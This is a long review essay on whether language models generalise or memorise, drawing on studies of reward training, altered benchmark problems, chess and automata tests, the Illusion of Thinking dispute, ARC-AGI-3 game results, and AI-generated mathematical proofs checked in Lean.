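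This also limits what we can conclude from the poor result of supervised training in Yuan and colleagues' study. Their supervised model was trained on its own correct answers, and it had few of those at first. It might have learned much more from worked examples of combinations.

### Building shortcuts from known steps

Abdulsalam and colleagues controlled the entire training of a small transformer. They first trained it on invented rules for replacing strings of letters, such as "dff" with "b", then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a target letter. Its answers could be at most 256 tokens long, too short to solve the harder problems one rule at a time.

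The model learned to merge steps. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it can turn "bae" directly into "a". The first stage of training did not include these shortcuts, and the reward depended only on the format and the final letter. The shortcuts became common late in reward training, after the model had improved at the original steps. The base model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups within 1,024 attempts, while the trained model could solve such problems within 16.

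A supervised version, trained on its own successful answers, also tried many shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules. It learned to copy everything in those answers, including any invalid steps that did no harm. Reward training also used wrong answers, so it discouraged steps that were more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B and circuits of logic gates. They first taught the model to remove one gate at a time, then rewarded correct final answers. The rewarded model solved some circuits within 16 attempts that the earlier version rarely solved within 1,024, always using at least one valid shortcut. One shortcut was replacing "X or (Y xor Y)" with X, which works because xor is true only when its two inputs differ, so "Y xor Y" is always false. The researchers had never demonstrated this shortcut, and no training problem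 required it, but the model applied it correctly in 7 of 9 test circuits.

This is good evidence of logic-like behaviour, because the shortcut is valid whatever X and Y stand for. It is weaker evidence that reward training created the underlying rule, since Qwen3's original training data probably included Boolean algebra. The limit on answer length also made the problems harder, and the base models might have solved more of them with room to write every step.

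In the letter experiment, the model developed useful shortcuts only if the first stage had included runs of consecutive reductions. Scattering the same share of reductions among other steps was not enough. Reward training therefore built on procedures the model had partly learned.

Models that build on known steps have so far been unable to solve some kinds of new problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on Countdown could solve larger puzzles and use arrangements of operations they had not practised, though some lopsided arrangements remained difficult. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to write simulation programs and combined skills they had learned separately, but accuracy stayed near zero when a problem required a qualitatively different solution.

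### Good moves without symmetry

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) examines what models learn from reward training on tic-tac-toe. The game has only 5,478 reachable positions, so a computer can calculate the best moves in all of them. Nagar and Tan used GRPO to train three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. At their best, the trained models chose a best move in 27% to 76% of positions, compared with 0.4% to 8% for untrained models that had to use the same answer format.

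Much of this gain came from learning to make legal moves. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best model, chose a legal move only 11.7% of the time before training. In positions with at least five legal moves, picking a legal move at random would give a best move 39.2% of the time. The trained Qwen2.5-1.5B found a best move 63.6% of the time, but the other two models did so only about 33% of the time, so they had not learned to choose well among legal moves.

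Nagar and Tan kept some positions out of training, along with all their rotations and reflections. Qwen2.5-1.5B did almost as well on these (71.9%) as on the training positions (72.9%), so it had not just memorised the positions. But when two boards were rotations or reflections of each other, it chose matching moves only about 57% of the time. This rose to about 60% for pairs in which each board had a single best move, where a perfect player would score 100%.

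Some of these mismatches are ordinary mistakes. The model found the best move in about 62% of positions that had only one, so if its errors on the two boards were independent, it would get both right only about 39% of the time. It therefore treated symmetric boards somewhat alike, but it did not consistently follow the rule that turning the board also turns the best move.

Nagar and Tan also used sparse autoencoders to examine the model's internal activity. They scored how clearly different kinds of position separated along the main direction of a map of this activity, with higher scores meaning clearer separation.

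| Property of the position | Before reward training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 |
| Stage of play | 274 | 2,330 |
| Strategic situation, such as having to block | 82 | 194 |
| Symmetry | 26 | 12 |

These numbers measure how prominent a property is, not how much information the model has about it. Probes could read the stage of play perfectly both before and after training. Their score for the strategic situation barely changed, from 0.686 before training to 0.684 afterwards, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise concludes that reward training changes a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

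The map comes from a middle layer, which may not be where the model chooses its move. When Nagar and Tan patched in activity from a similar board at layer 25 of 28, the model played that board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 10 without patching. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. Nagar and Tan also read the representations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote its reasoning, and the model may have worked out some of its strategy while writing it. The symmetry test uses only the final moves, so it avoids these problems and is the stronger evidence that the model had not learned a general rule.

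### Evidence from larger models

Nagar and Tan's experiment shows that rewards can make a small model much better at tic-tac-toe without making it treat symmetric boards consistently. The rewards did not directly encourage treating those boards alike, and small models have less capacity for strategy. Nagar and Tan do not claim that their findings apply to the largest models, and a larger model might learn the game differently.

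There is also evidence that rewards help somewhat larger models combine steps. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second, then tested models on chains of three problems.

| Model size (parameters) | Rewards on original problems | Rewards on two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
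| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These average accuracies do not show whether the models could already have solved the longer chains with enough attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this on models of similar size, but with ordinary benchmarks instead of deliberately built combinations. Outside researchers usually can't make either comparison for the strongest commercial models, because developers rarely release the versions from before reward training. A larger base model probably succeeds occasionally on more combinations, which gives reward training more correct answers to reinforce but also makes it harder to establish that any particular combination was new.

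## Tests on altered and unfamiliar problems

Researchers can test any model, including commercial ones they cannot inspect, by altering a problem and checking whether the model still solves it. A drop in accuracy may mean the model relied on stored solutions instead of applying a rule based on the problem's form.

Some tests change a problem's surface details, such as the names and numbers in a word problem, but keep its logic. Others change the rule and leave the surface alone, so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. Researchers then compare accuracy on the original and altered versions. Unlike these tests, ARC-AGI requires a model to infer a new rule from examples.

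### Sums in base 9 and new numbers in old problems

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks and tested GPT-4 and three other models. One task was to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten but the procedure is otherwise the one taught in school. In 45 + 38, for example, 5 + 8 makes thirteen, which is one nine and four ones, so the last digit is 4, the 1 carries, and the answer is 84 instead of 83. The models did better than guessing but clearly worse than in base 10. To check whether the models had understood the change, Wu and colleagues also asked simpler questions, such as which number follows another in base 9.

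Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) instead changed only surface details, building the benchmark GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 problems from GSM8K into templates and filling them with new names and numbers. The models, which included GPT-4o, scored differently on different versions of the same problems, and usually did worse when the numbers changed. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered scores more than changing the numbers did. When a problem about counting kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, some models subtracted the five.

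These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old and a system that can solve an open research problem is unlikely to have trouble with two-digit sums in any base. But some models from 2026 are still sensitive to changes that don't affect the logic of a problem.

### Reasons for a drop in accuracy

Suppose a model gets 95% of base-10 sums right but only 60% of base-9 sums. It may have no general rule for carrying, only partial rules that fit base 10. It may also have learned the general rule but make more errors when it applies it in base 9, because each step conflicts with a strong tendency to add in base 10. Or it may have treated the problems as base-10 sums. Researchers could detect this from its wrong answers, since it would answer 83 to 45 + 38 instead of 84.

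A model can also do worse on new questions because it met the original ones during training, which researchers call contamination. Its score on the original questions then overstates its ability, and it will do worse on new ones even if they are no harder. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that models did worse on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one, although human competitors did better in 2025. Some of the 2024 problems may have been in the models' training data.

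A well-designed test can rule out some of these explanations. Building both versions of a question from one template keeps their difficulty similar. Stating the rule in the prompt should help a model that lacks it, but not one that has learned the rule but applies it unreliably. Adding more steps of the same kind reveals slips because they accumulate. A counterexample may be enough to correct the answer of a model that has only misread the question.

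### The same questions about invented facts

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) applied the template method to longer texts. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, on subjects such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of every article by replacing its people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept each version consistent. For example, if an article reported 14 casualties, 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers also had to add up.

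On an earlier benchmark, CofCA, models reasoned less well about fictitious material than about factual material. But CofCA used different passages and questions for the two, and Tighidet and colleagues argue that this mismatch alone could explain the gap. In their own test, they gave each fictitious question the same structure as a factual one.

They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-OSS-120B, two Qwen3.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Every model still did worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the invented facts, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. The drop was generally largest for questions that required an inference other than calculating with numbers or dates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best across all question types combined, scoring 95.7% on the factual versions and 92.3% on the fictitious ones. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

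When the models got a fictitious reasoning question wrong, they gave the answer to the factual version only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time, so they were not simply reciting the original facts. Memory could still have helped, though. A model might use memorized facts to confirm an answer when the text agrees with them, and rely on the text alone when the two conflict. It would then do better on factual articles without giving factual answers to questions about fictitious ones.

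Some of the gap probably has nothing to do with reasoning. Tighidet and colleagues included questions that required only finding a fact stated in the text. GPT-OSS-20B scored 7.0 points lower on the fictitious versions of both these and the reasoning questions, and GPT-OSS-120B's two drops were also nearly equal. These models may have more trouble reading about unfamiliar things than drawing conclusions about them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, lost 7.8 points on the reasoning questions and only 3.1 on the fact-finding ones.

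Conflict with memory can also lower accuracy. In further tests, Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the entities in each article. Accuracy fell until about half the entities were fictitious, then partly recovered as more were replaced. A half-altered article about the Apollo programme contradicts what a model has stored about the real one, whereas a completely fictitious article may not lead the model to recall the real programme. More reasoning did not remove the gap, which for GPT-OSS-20B was 3.1 points at the lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 at the highest.

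### Illegal moves on strange chessboards

In chess, researchers can vary how familiar a problem is without changing the rules. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, compared three sets of 500 positions. Each position in the most familiar set had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. For the less familiar set, they played ten random moves for each side and discarded any position found in the database. For the least familiar set, they placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

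Each model read a line of text describing the board and had to propose the best move. Good moves may be harder for anyone to find on an unfamiliar board, but checking that a move is legal needs no strategy. The share of illegal moves is therefore a better test of whether a model follows the rules than the quality of its moves.

| Model | Illegal moves, familiar positions | After random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
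|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The GPT figures are for moves written as a starting and a target square, and the others are for standard chess notation. Claude's last figure is too high because a length limit cut off 200 of its 500 answers, and Pleiss and colleagues counted those without a legal move as illegal. The rate was 54.3% without the cut-off answers.

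The player to move is in check in 54.0% of the positions with randomly placed pieces, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones, so the two sets differ in more than familiarity. A player in check must deal with the threat to the king, which rules out most moves that would otherwise be legal. In one example, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning proposed a knight capture that left the king in check.

Check accounts for much, but not all, of the increase in illegal moves. GPT-4o's rate still rose from the second set to the third when Pleiss and colleagues looked only at positions without check. But GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in only 0.9% of the randomly placed positions without check, compared with 21.9% of those with check. Almost all of its remaining failures were therefore failures to respond to a check.

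Pleiss and colleagues suggest that chains of thought mainly amplify memorisation, because each extra token improved play proportionally less in unfamiliar positions. But with more reasoning, GPT-5's rate of illegal moves on boards with randomly placed pieces fell from 65.0% to 12.4%. Memorisation can hardly explain this, since a model is unlikely to have stored answers for boards that no game would produce. It seems more likely that the model knew the rules and needed written steps to apply them to an unfamiliar board. It used about 17,000 tokens per position on the random boards and about 3,400 on the familiar ones.

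Pleiss and colleagues did not test people on the same boards. They cite an experiment in which chess players looking for checks in an unfamiliar notation became slower but still made errors less than 1% of the time. The study used Claude and Gemini only at their lowest reasoning settings, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since then.

### New constraints for a simple machine

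A finite automaton is a machine that moves between a finite number of states as it reads a string, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. For example, a machine that accepts strings with an even number of a's needs two states and switches between them whenever it reads an "a". In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) asked models to construct an automaton from a description of the strings it should accept.

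The researchers collected 90 problems from textbooks and online courses and created 180 new ones. They wrote 60 of the new problems by hand, mostly by combining constraints in unusual ways. For the other 120, they generated random automata and derived a formula for the strings each one accepts. All three models answered every factual question about automata correctly, so they could give the correct definitions.

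| Model | Known problems | New problems | New, told to reason step by step | New, with four standard methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2% | 20.7% | 16.7% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0% | 29.3% | 23.3% | 54.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89.5% | 59.1% | 51.9% | Frequent timeouts |

In one pair of problems, all three models solved the known version, which required a machine that accepts strings of a's and b's whose third-to-last symbol is "a". They all failed the new version, which required the fourth-to-last symbol to be "a" and also ruled out any "bb" before an "a". Gemini's machine accepted "aaa", which has no fourth-to-last symbol. Zhao and colleagues' small models had also failed on a new combination of two operations they knew.

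Shelat and colleagues conclude that success on the known problems mainly reflects memorisation. The size of the drop is weak evidence for this because the two sets are not equally difficult. The researchers rated 41% of the new problems as hard, and a generated problem counted as hard if its smallest correct machine needed at least 13 states. In the example above, moving from the third-to-last to the fourth-to-last symbol doubles the number of states from 8 to 16, before counting any that the rule about "bb" adds. A fairer comparison would have matched known and new problems by the number of states.

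There are other reasons to treat the figures with caution. The published script limits each answer to 4,000 tokens, which could cut off long constructions. The scores on known problems don't match whole numbers out of 90 (84.2% would be 75.8 problems), so it is unclear how many problems each model attempted. Gemini's score on new problems nearly doubled when the prompt named four standard construction methods, so many of its failures did not come from a lack of ability.

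We can learn more about the causes from the individual mistakes. Some were misreadings. For example, a model took the formula a\*(a+b)(a+b)\*a to mean any string ending in "a". In this notation, "+" means "or" and "\*" means any number of repetitions, so the string must also have at least two symbols, which rules out the single letter "a". Another mistake was a failure of execution. A model correctly stated that strings had to end in "ab", then built a machine for strings ending in "ba".

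Shelat and colleagues also gave the models up to three hints on problems they had failed. The first hint listed strings that the machine had wrongly accepted or rejected. If the model failed again, the next hint identified the faulty stage of its reasoning, and the last stated the exact error. The models eventually solved all the easy problems, usually after the first hint, which suggests that they had misread the problems or made isolated mistakes. Between 39% and 54% of the hard problems remained unsolved even after the last hint. Fixing one error in a large machine often isn't enough, because every state has to be consistent with the others.

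These models are no longer the strongest either. OpenAI, for example, has since released GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple started a much larger argument in June 2025. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

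The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Their accuracy fell to nearly zero on every puzzle beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that point the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although most were far from their token limits. Models without long reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, but failed sooner as the puzzles grew. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

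In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three people, so some of the models' zero scores were for impossible puzzles. Lawsen also argued that long answers ran into output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, but the limit for most models was 64,000. In another person's replication, a model stopped partway and wrote that it did so "to avoid making this too long".

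Lawsen then asked several models for a program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs were correct, though he ran only a few trials. He took this as evidence that the models understood the solution and had failed only at writing out the moves.

In a revision of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible crossings and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that the models had failed long before reaching any output limit. With eight disks, the models typically made their first illegal move around move 40 of 255. This is a strong reply, because a model that cut its answer short to save space would produce an incomplete list of moves, not an early illegal move.

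Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, examined the question about output length directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns had trouble with as few as four disks. They usually made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

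On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini reliably handled 100 pairs with a four-person boat when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions. Two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this moves all 100 pairs in 197 crossings, so a model can follow a simple rule for a long time. The hardest versions had only four or five pairs but a three-person boat, which leaves far fewer valid sequences of moves. Gemini also had little trouble with a two-person boat. The models in the Apple study mostly failed with three pairs and a two-person boat, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. Their failure on such a small puzzle was therefore not a general limit of reasoning models, even in 2025.

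### Knowing a procedure and carrying it out

Occasional mistakes alone could explain a collapse on long puzzles. A model that makes a mistake on 0.5% of moves will complete a five-disk tower 86% of the time, an eight-disk tower 28% of the time and a ten-disk tower less than 1% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues also found that stating the solution procedure in the prompt did not help. They saw this as a further weakness in the models, since following a procedure should be easier than discovering one. The result also suggests that the models had not been failing because they lacked the procedure.

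But a constant error rate per move can't fully explain the failures. If the rate were constant, the size of the tower would not affect how likely the first mistake was to come at a given move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, so its error rate seems to have depended on the size of the puzzle. Random choice of tokens was not the main cause either, since DeepSeek-R1 collapsed slightly earlier, at eight disks instead of nine, when it always chose the most likely token.

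Other mistakes look less like slips. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt at the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi by Qwen3-4B, a small model. Its first 22 moves were correct and the 23rd was illegal, but it continued and reported the puzzle solved after 63 moves. Seven disks need at least 127 moves, and six need at least 63. The model may have switched to the solution to a smaller puzzle, though one case can't establish that.

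Asking a model to write a program tests whether it knows a procedure without making it carry out each step, but the Tower of Hanoi is a poor choice for this test. Its solution appears in many programming textbooks, so a model could reproduce the program from memory. Shojaee and colleagues gave this as one reason for not allowing models to use code.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) avoided this problem with randomly generated logical functions. Each function is the xor of many terms. A term is true only if its switch is on and a particular set of other inputs are all true. The model receives the first few terms and a batch of examples, and has to find the next term. The next term's switch is on in these examples, and all later switches are off.

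To solve this, the model calculates what the known terms contribute to each example and cancels that contribution from the result. Suppose the known terms together give "true" but the result is "false". The missing term must then be true, so all of its inputs must be true in that example. Comparing enough examples shows which inputs belong to the term.

The method and the number of examples it needs are the same whether the model starts with two known terms or sixty. Only the amount of cancelling increases. If there are 32 examples and about half the known terms are switched on in each, the model has to evaluate about 960 active terms when sixty are known, compared with about 32 when two are known. With 960 terms, even an error rate of 0.1% per term would spoil most attempts. Koplow and colleagues always supplied the earlier terms correctly, so mistakes could not carry over from one step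 to the next.

Without tools, the models' accuracy collapsed as the number of known terms grew, and it collapsed sooner in smaller models. When they could write and run code, neither the small nor the most advanced models showed the same collapse. The prompt contained the same information in both conditions, and the models could not have memorised the functions' terms because the functions were random. This is good evidence that the models could work out the right procedure and that much of the failure came from carrying it out token by token. But once a model has written the program, the computer applies the rule, so success with code does not show that the model can reliably chain many steps by itself.

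## How the strongest systems perform on new games and unsolved problems

The strongest systems of late 2026 combine a language model with tools, stored notes and long written reasoning. Two kinds of test are hard for them to pass by memorising answers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules by playing. Open problems in mathematics have no solution in any training text, because nobody has found one.

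### From grid puzzles to games

Chollet began the ARC series in 2019. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. The best competition score reached 55.5% in 2024 (ARC Prize, 2024), and OpenAI's o3 scored higher at the end of that year.

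ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the format, but its puzzles take several steps of reasoning, and people need about five minutes for each, up from 30 seconds. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition entry of 2025 solved 24%, at 20 cents per puzzle. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry of 2026 solved 91.25%.

These scores are weaker evidence than they seem that the models can infer new rules. A company can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. A test puzzle is then new but closely resembles many puzzles in the training data. The Foundation believes this happened with both sets of puzzles, whether or not the companies intended it. It cites the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which took the number 3 to mean green and 6 to mean magenta.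 Those are the colours ARC puzzles use for these numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC.

### Games without instructions

The Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Each of its games shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely only on very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide, that things fall, and that some things pursue goals.

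To keep the games distinct, the designers used a test that resembles compression. They checked whether one program could solve two games in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If each game takes 100 lines to solve separately and a single 100-line program solves both, the games probably share too much. The designers also had a program press buttons at random for a million steps, to make sure luck alone would not beat any level after the first.

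The score depends on how many actions a system takes to complete each level. About 500 members of the public played the games, and for each level ARC Prize took the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system scores 100% if it completes every level in no more than the median number of actions. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason or run code for any length of time between moves.

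People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3. The best AI model at launch scored 0.51%, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%. Scores then rose quickly. The table shows results on ARC Prize's unpublished games, first with ARC Prize's standard setup and then with one that uses the developer's software for handling memory.

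| Date | Model | Standard setup | Developer's memory handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With OpenAI's memory handling and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. Instead, it found that frontier models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they have grasped it, to play about as efficiently as people. A loose collection of partial rules would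 more naturally lead a model to finish many levels inefficiently.

Astra also wrote notes to itself in a shorthand it made up during play. One read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". This is a three-step plan for two mechanisms, which Astra identified by their colour numbers. Each step combines an operation, an object and a target value, so the same form works for any mechanism in the game. Notes like these are better evidence than an explanation written after the fact, because in the standard setup they are the model's main record of what it has worked out, and later moves have to build on them. Nadgir and colleagues' small models likewise solved far more equations when they wrote down the current equation after every step.

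A system can learn the rules of a new game without storing them in the model's parameters. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard. The system tests a guess about the rules with a short batch of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. The model is never trained on the test games. Everything the system learns about a game is in those files or in the text the model is currently reading, and the model has to use its stored functions to interpret and apply it.

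The games test whether a model can work out how familiar parts fit together in a world it has not seen. The designers deliberately built them from objects, shapes and simple physics, so they do not show that a model can do without familiar parts. Developers may have trained models on many similar games since March, when 25 of these became public. That would make the scores weaker evidence that a model can adapt without preparation. But the model would still have to work out the mechanics of each unpublished game, because it would have practised investigating games, not learned the answers to these ones.

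### Why one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from the same model, so a difference in its stored functions can't explain the gap. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's software keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the older parts of a long conversation, so Astra did not have to work things out again. On the runs where both setups succeeded, OpenAI's used 49% fewer tokens.

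The amount of reasoning mattered much less when Astra could access its earlier reasoning. Across six reasoning settings, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory handling, and between 17.5% and 62.7% without it. Losing access to earlier reasoning seems to have caused most of the failures in the standard setup, since the same model could discover the rules with it.

Which score is fairer depends on the question. ARC Prize prefers the standard setup for comparing companies, and thinks a truly general system should manage its own notes.

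Human players, however, kept their ordinary memory of earlier moves, so the setup with OpenAI's memory handling is closer to the conditions they played under. This setup produced the highest scores, but it is also the hardest to examine because ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning OpenAI's software retains.

The dispute began in July, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the effect of the same two features on GPT-5.6 Sol. In one public game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, but Sol completed all six levels with the features on. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that general-purpose settings available to every customer are fair, but software built specifically for the benchmark is not.

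Software built for the games can make an even larger difference. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% in the official setup and 95.35% with this software. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because they reran any game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. Still, Sol evidently already had most of the ability to find the rules in July, when it seemed to be failing. The software gave it a method of investigation that it did not reliably follow unprompted.

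### How Chollet's position has moved

In 2024, Chollet regarded language models as a detour on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the ARC Prize Foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes his remark that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". After o3's result in December 2024, he accepted that some systems built on language models could recombine what they had stored. A year later, ARC Prize (2025) ranked reasoning systems "on par with the invention of LLMs".

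The Foundation's April 2026 paper on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark Chollet designed, kept his earlier view that models that answer without reasoning at length are limited to memorisation and "interpolative retrieval". It noted that even the latest of these models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. It said reasoning models have some real ability to adapt, but only in fields where the underlying model already has enough knowledge and software can check answers exactly. It argued that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge of a field in this way.

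Astra's results five months later are hard to reconcile with that last claim, because the games are designed not to require outside knowledge. Developers may have covered this kind of game in training by then, which would make the results consistent with the claim. But the claim becomes untestable if any success is taken as proof that training covered the field.

In a September post that Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but did not call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. In 2024, Chollet said that a critical mass of cases of adapting to truly new tasks would change his mind. A set of unpublished games seems to meet that condition, at least for systems that can write and keep notes.

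The Foundation released the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December and plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal. The new test will shift the Foundation's focus to tasks that require new ideas instead of the application of known ones, which the organisers call the "invention gap".

### Proofs nobody had written before

Mathematics already provides some evidence on invention. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and is extended to complex numbers s. Under the hypothesis, every s at which the function equals zero has a real part of 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly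 the prime numbers are distributed.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the proved theorem exactly matches the Mathlib statement. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false one. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not assume its conclusion as an extra axiom.

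There are now many proofs besides the famous one, so it is less likely to be a special case. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

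Most of the 372 AI results needed a general argument. Only 78 of them, or 21%, were counterexamples, which are single cases that refute a general claim. A computer can sometimes find a counterexample by trying a great many candidates, so the results would be less impressive if most were of this kind. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found a similar share among the 300 most prominent open problems, where counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

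### What a checked proof settles

When a model proves a result that nobody had proved before, it may well recite the known lemmas and standard techniques that every proof uses, but the arrangement that leads from them to the conclusion was not in its training data. These systems therefore do more than retrieve whole solutions and fill in new values. Small adjustments to similar proofs also cannot easily explain how a model solved problems on which specialists had been stuck for decades, because the specialists knew those proofs too.

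A checked proof is also valid no matter what produced it. Each step in the finished text follows logically, even if finding the proof took guesswork and thousands of false starts.

The proof's reliability doesn't show that the model is equally reliable, however. Even one uncaught mistake per million lines would leave about 17 in the proof. A proof this long is more plausibly free of mistakes because a checker rejects faulty lines and the model tries again than because the model never makes a mistake.

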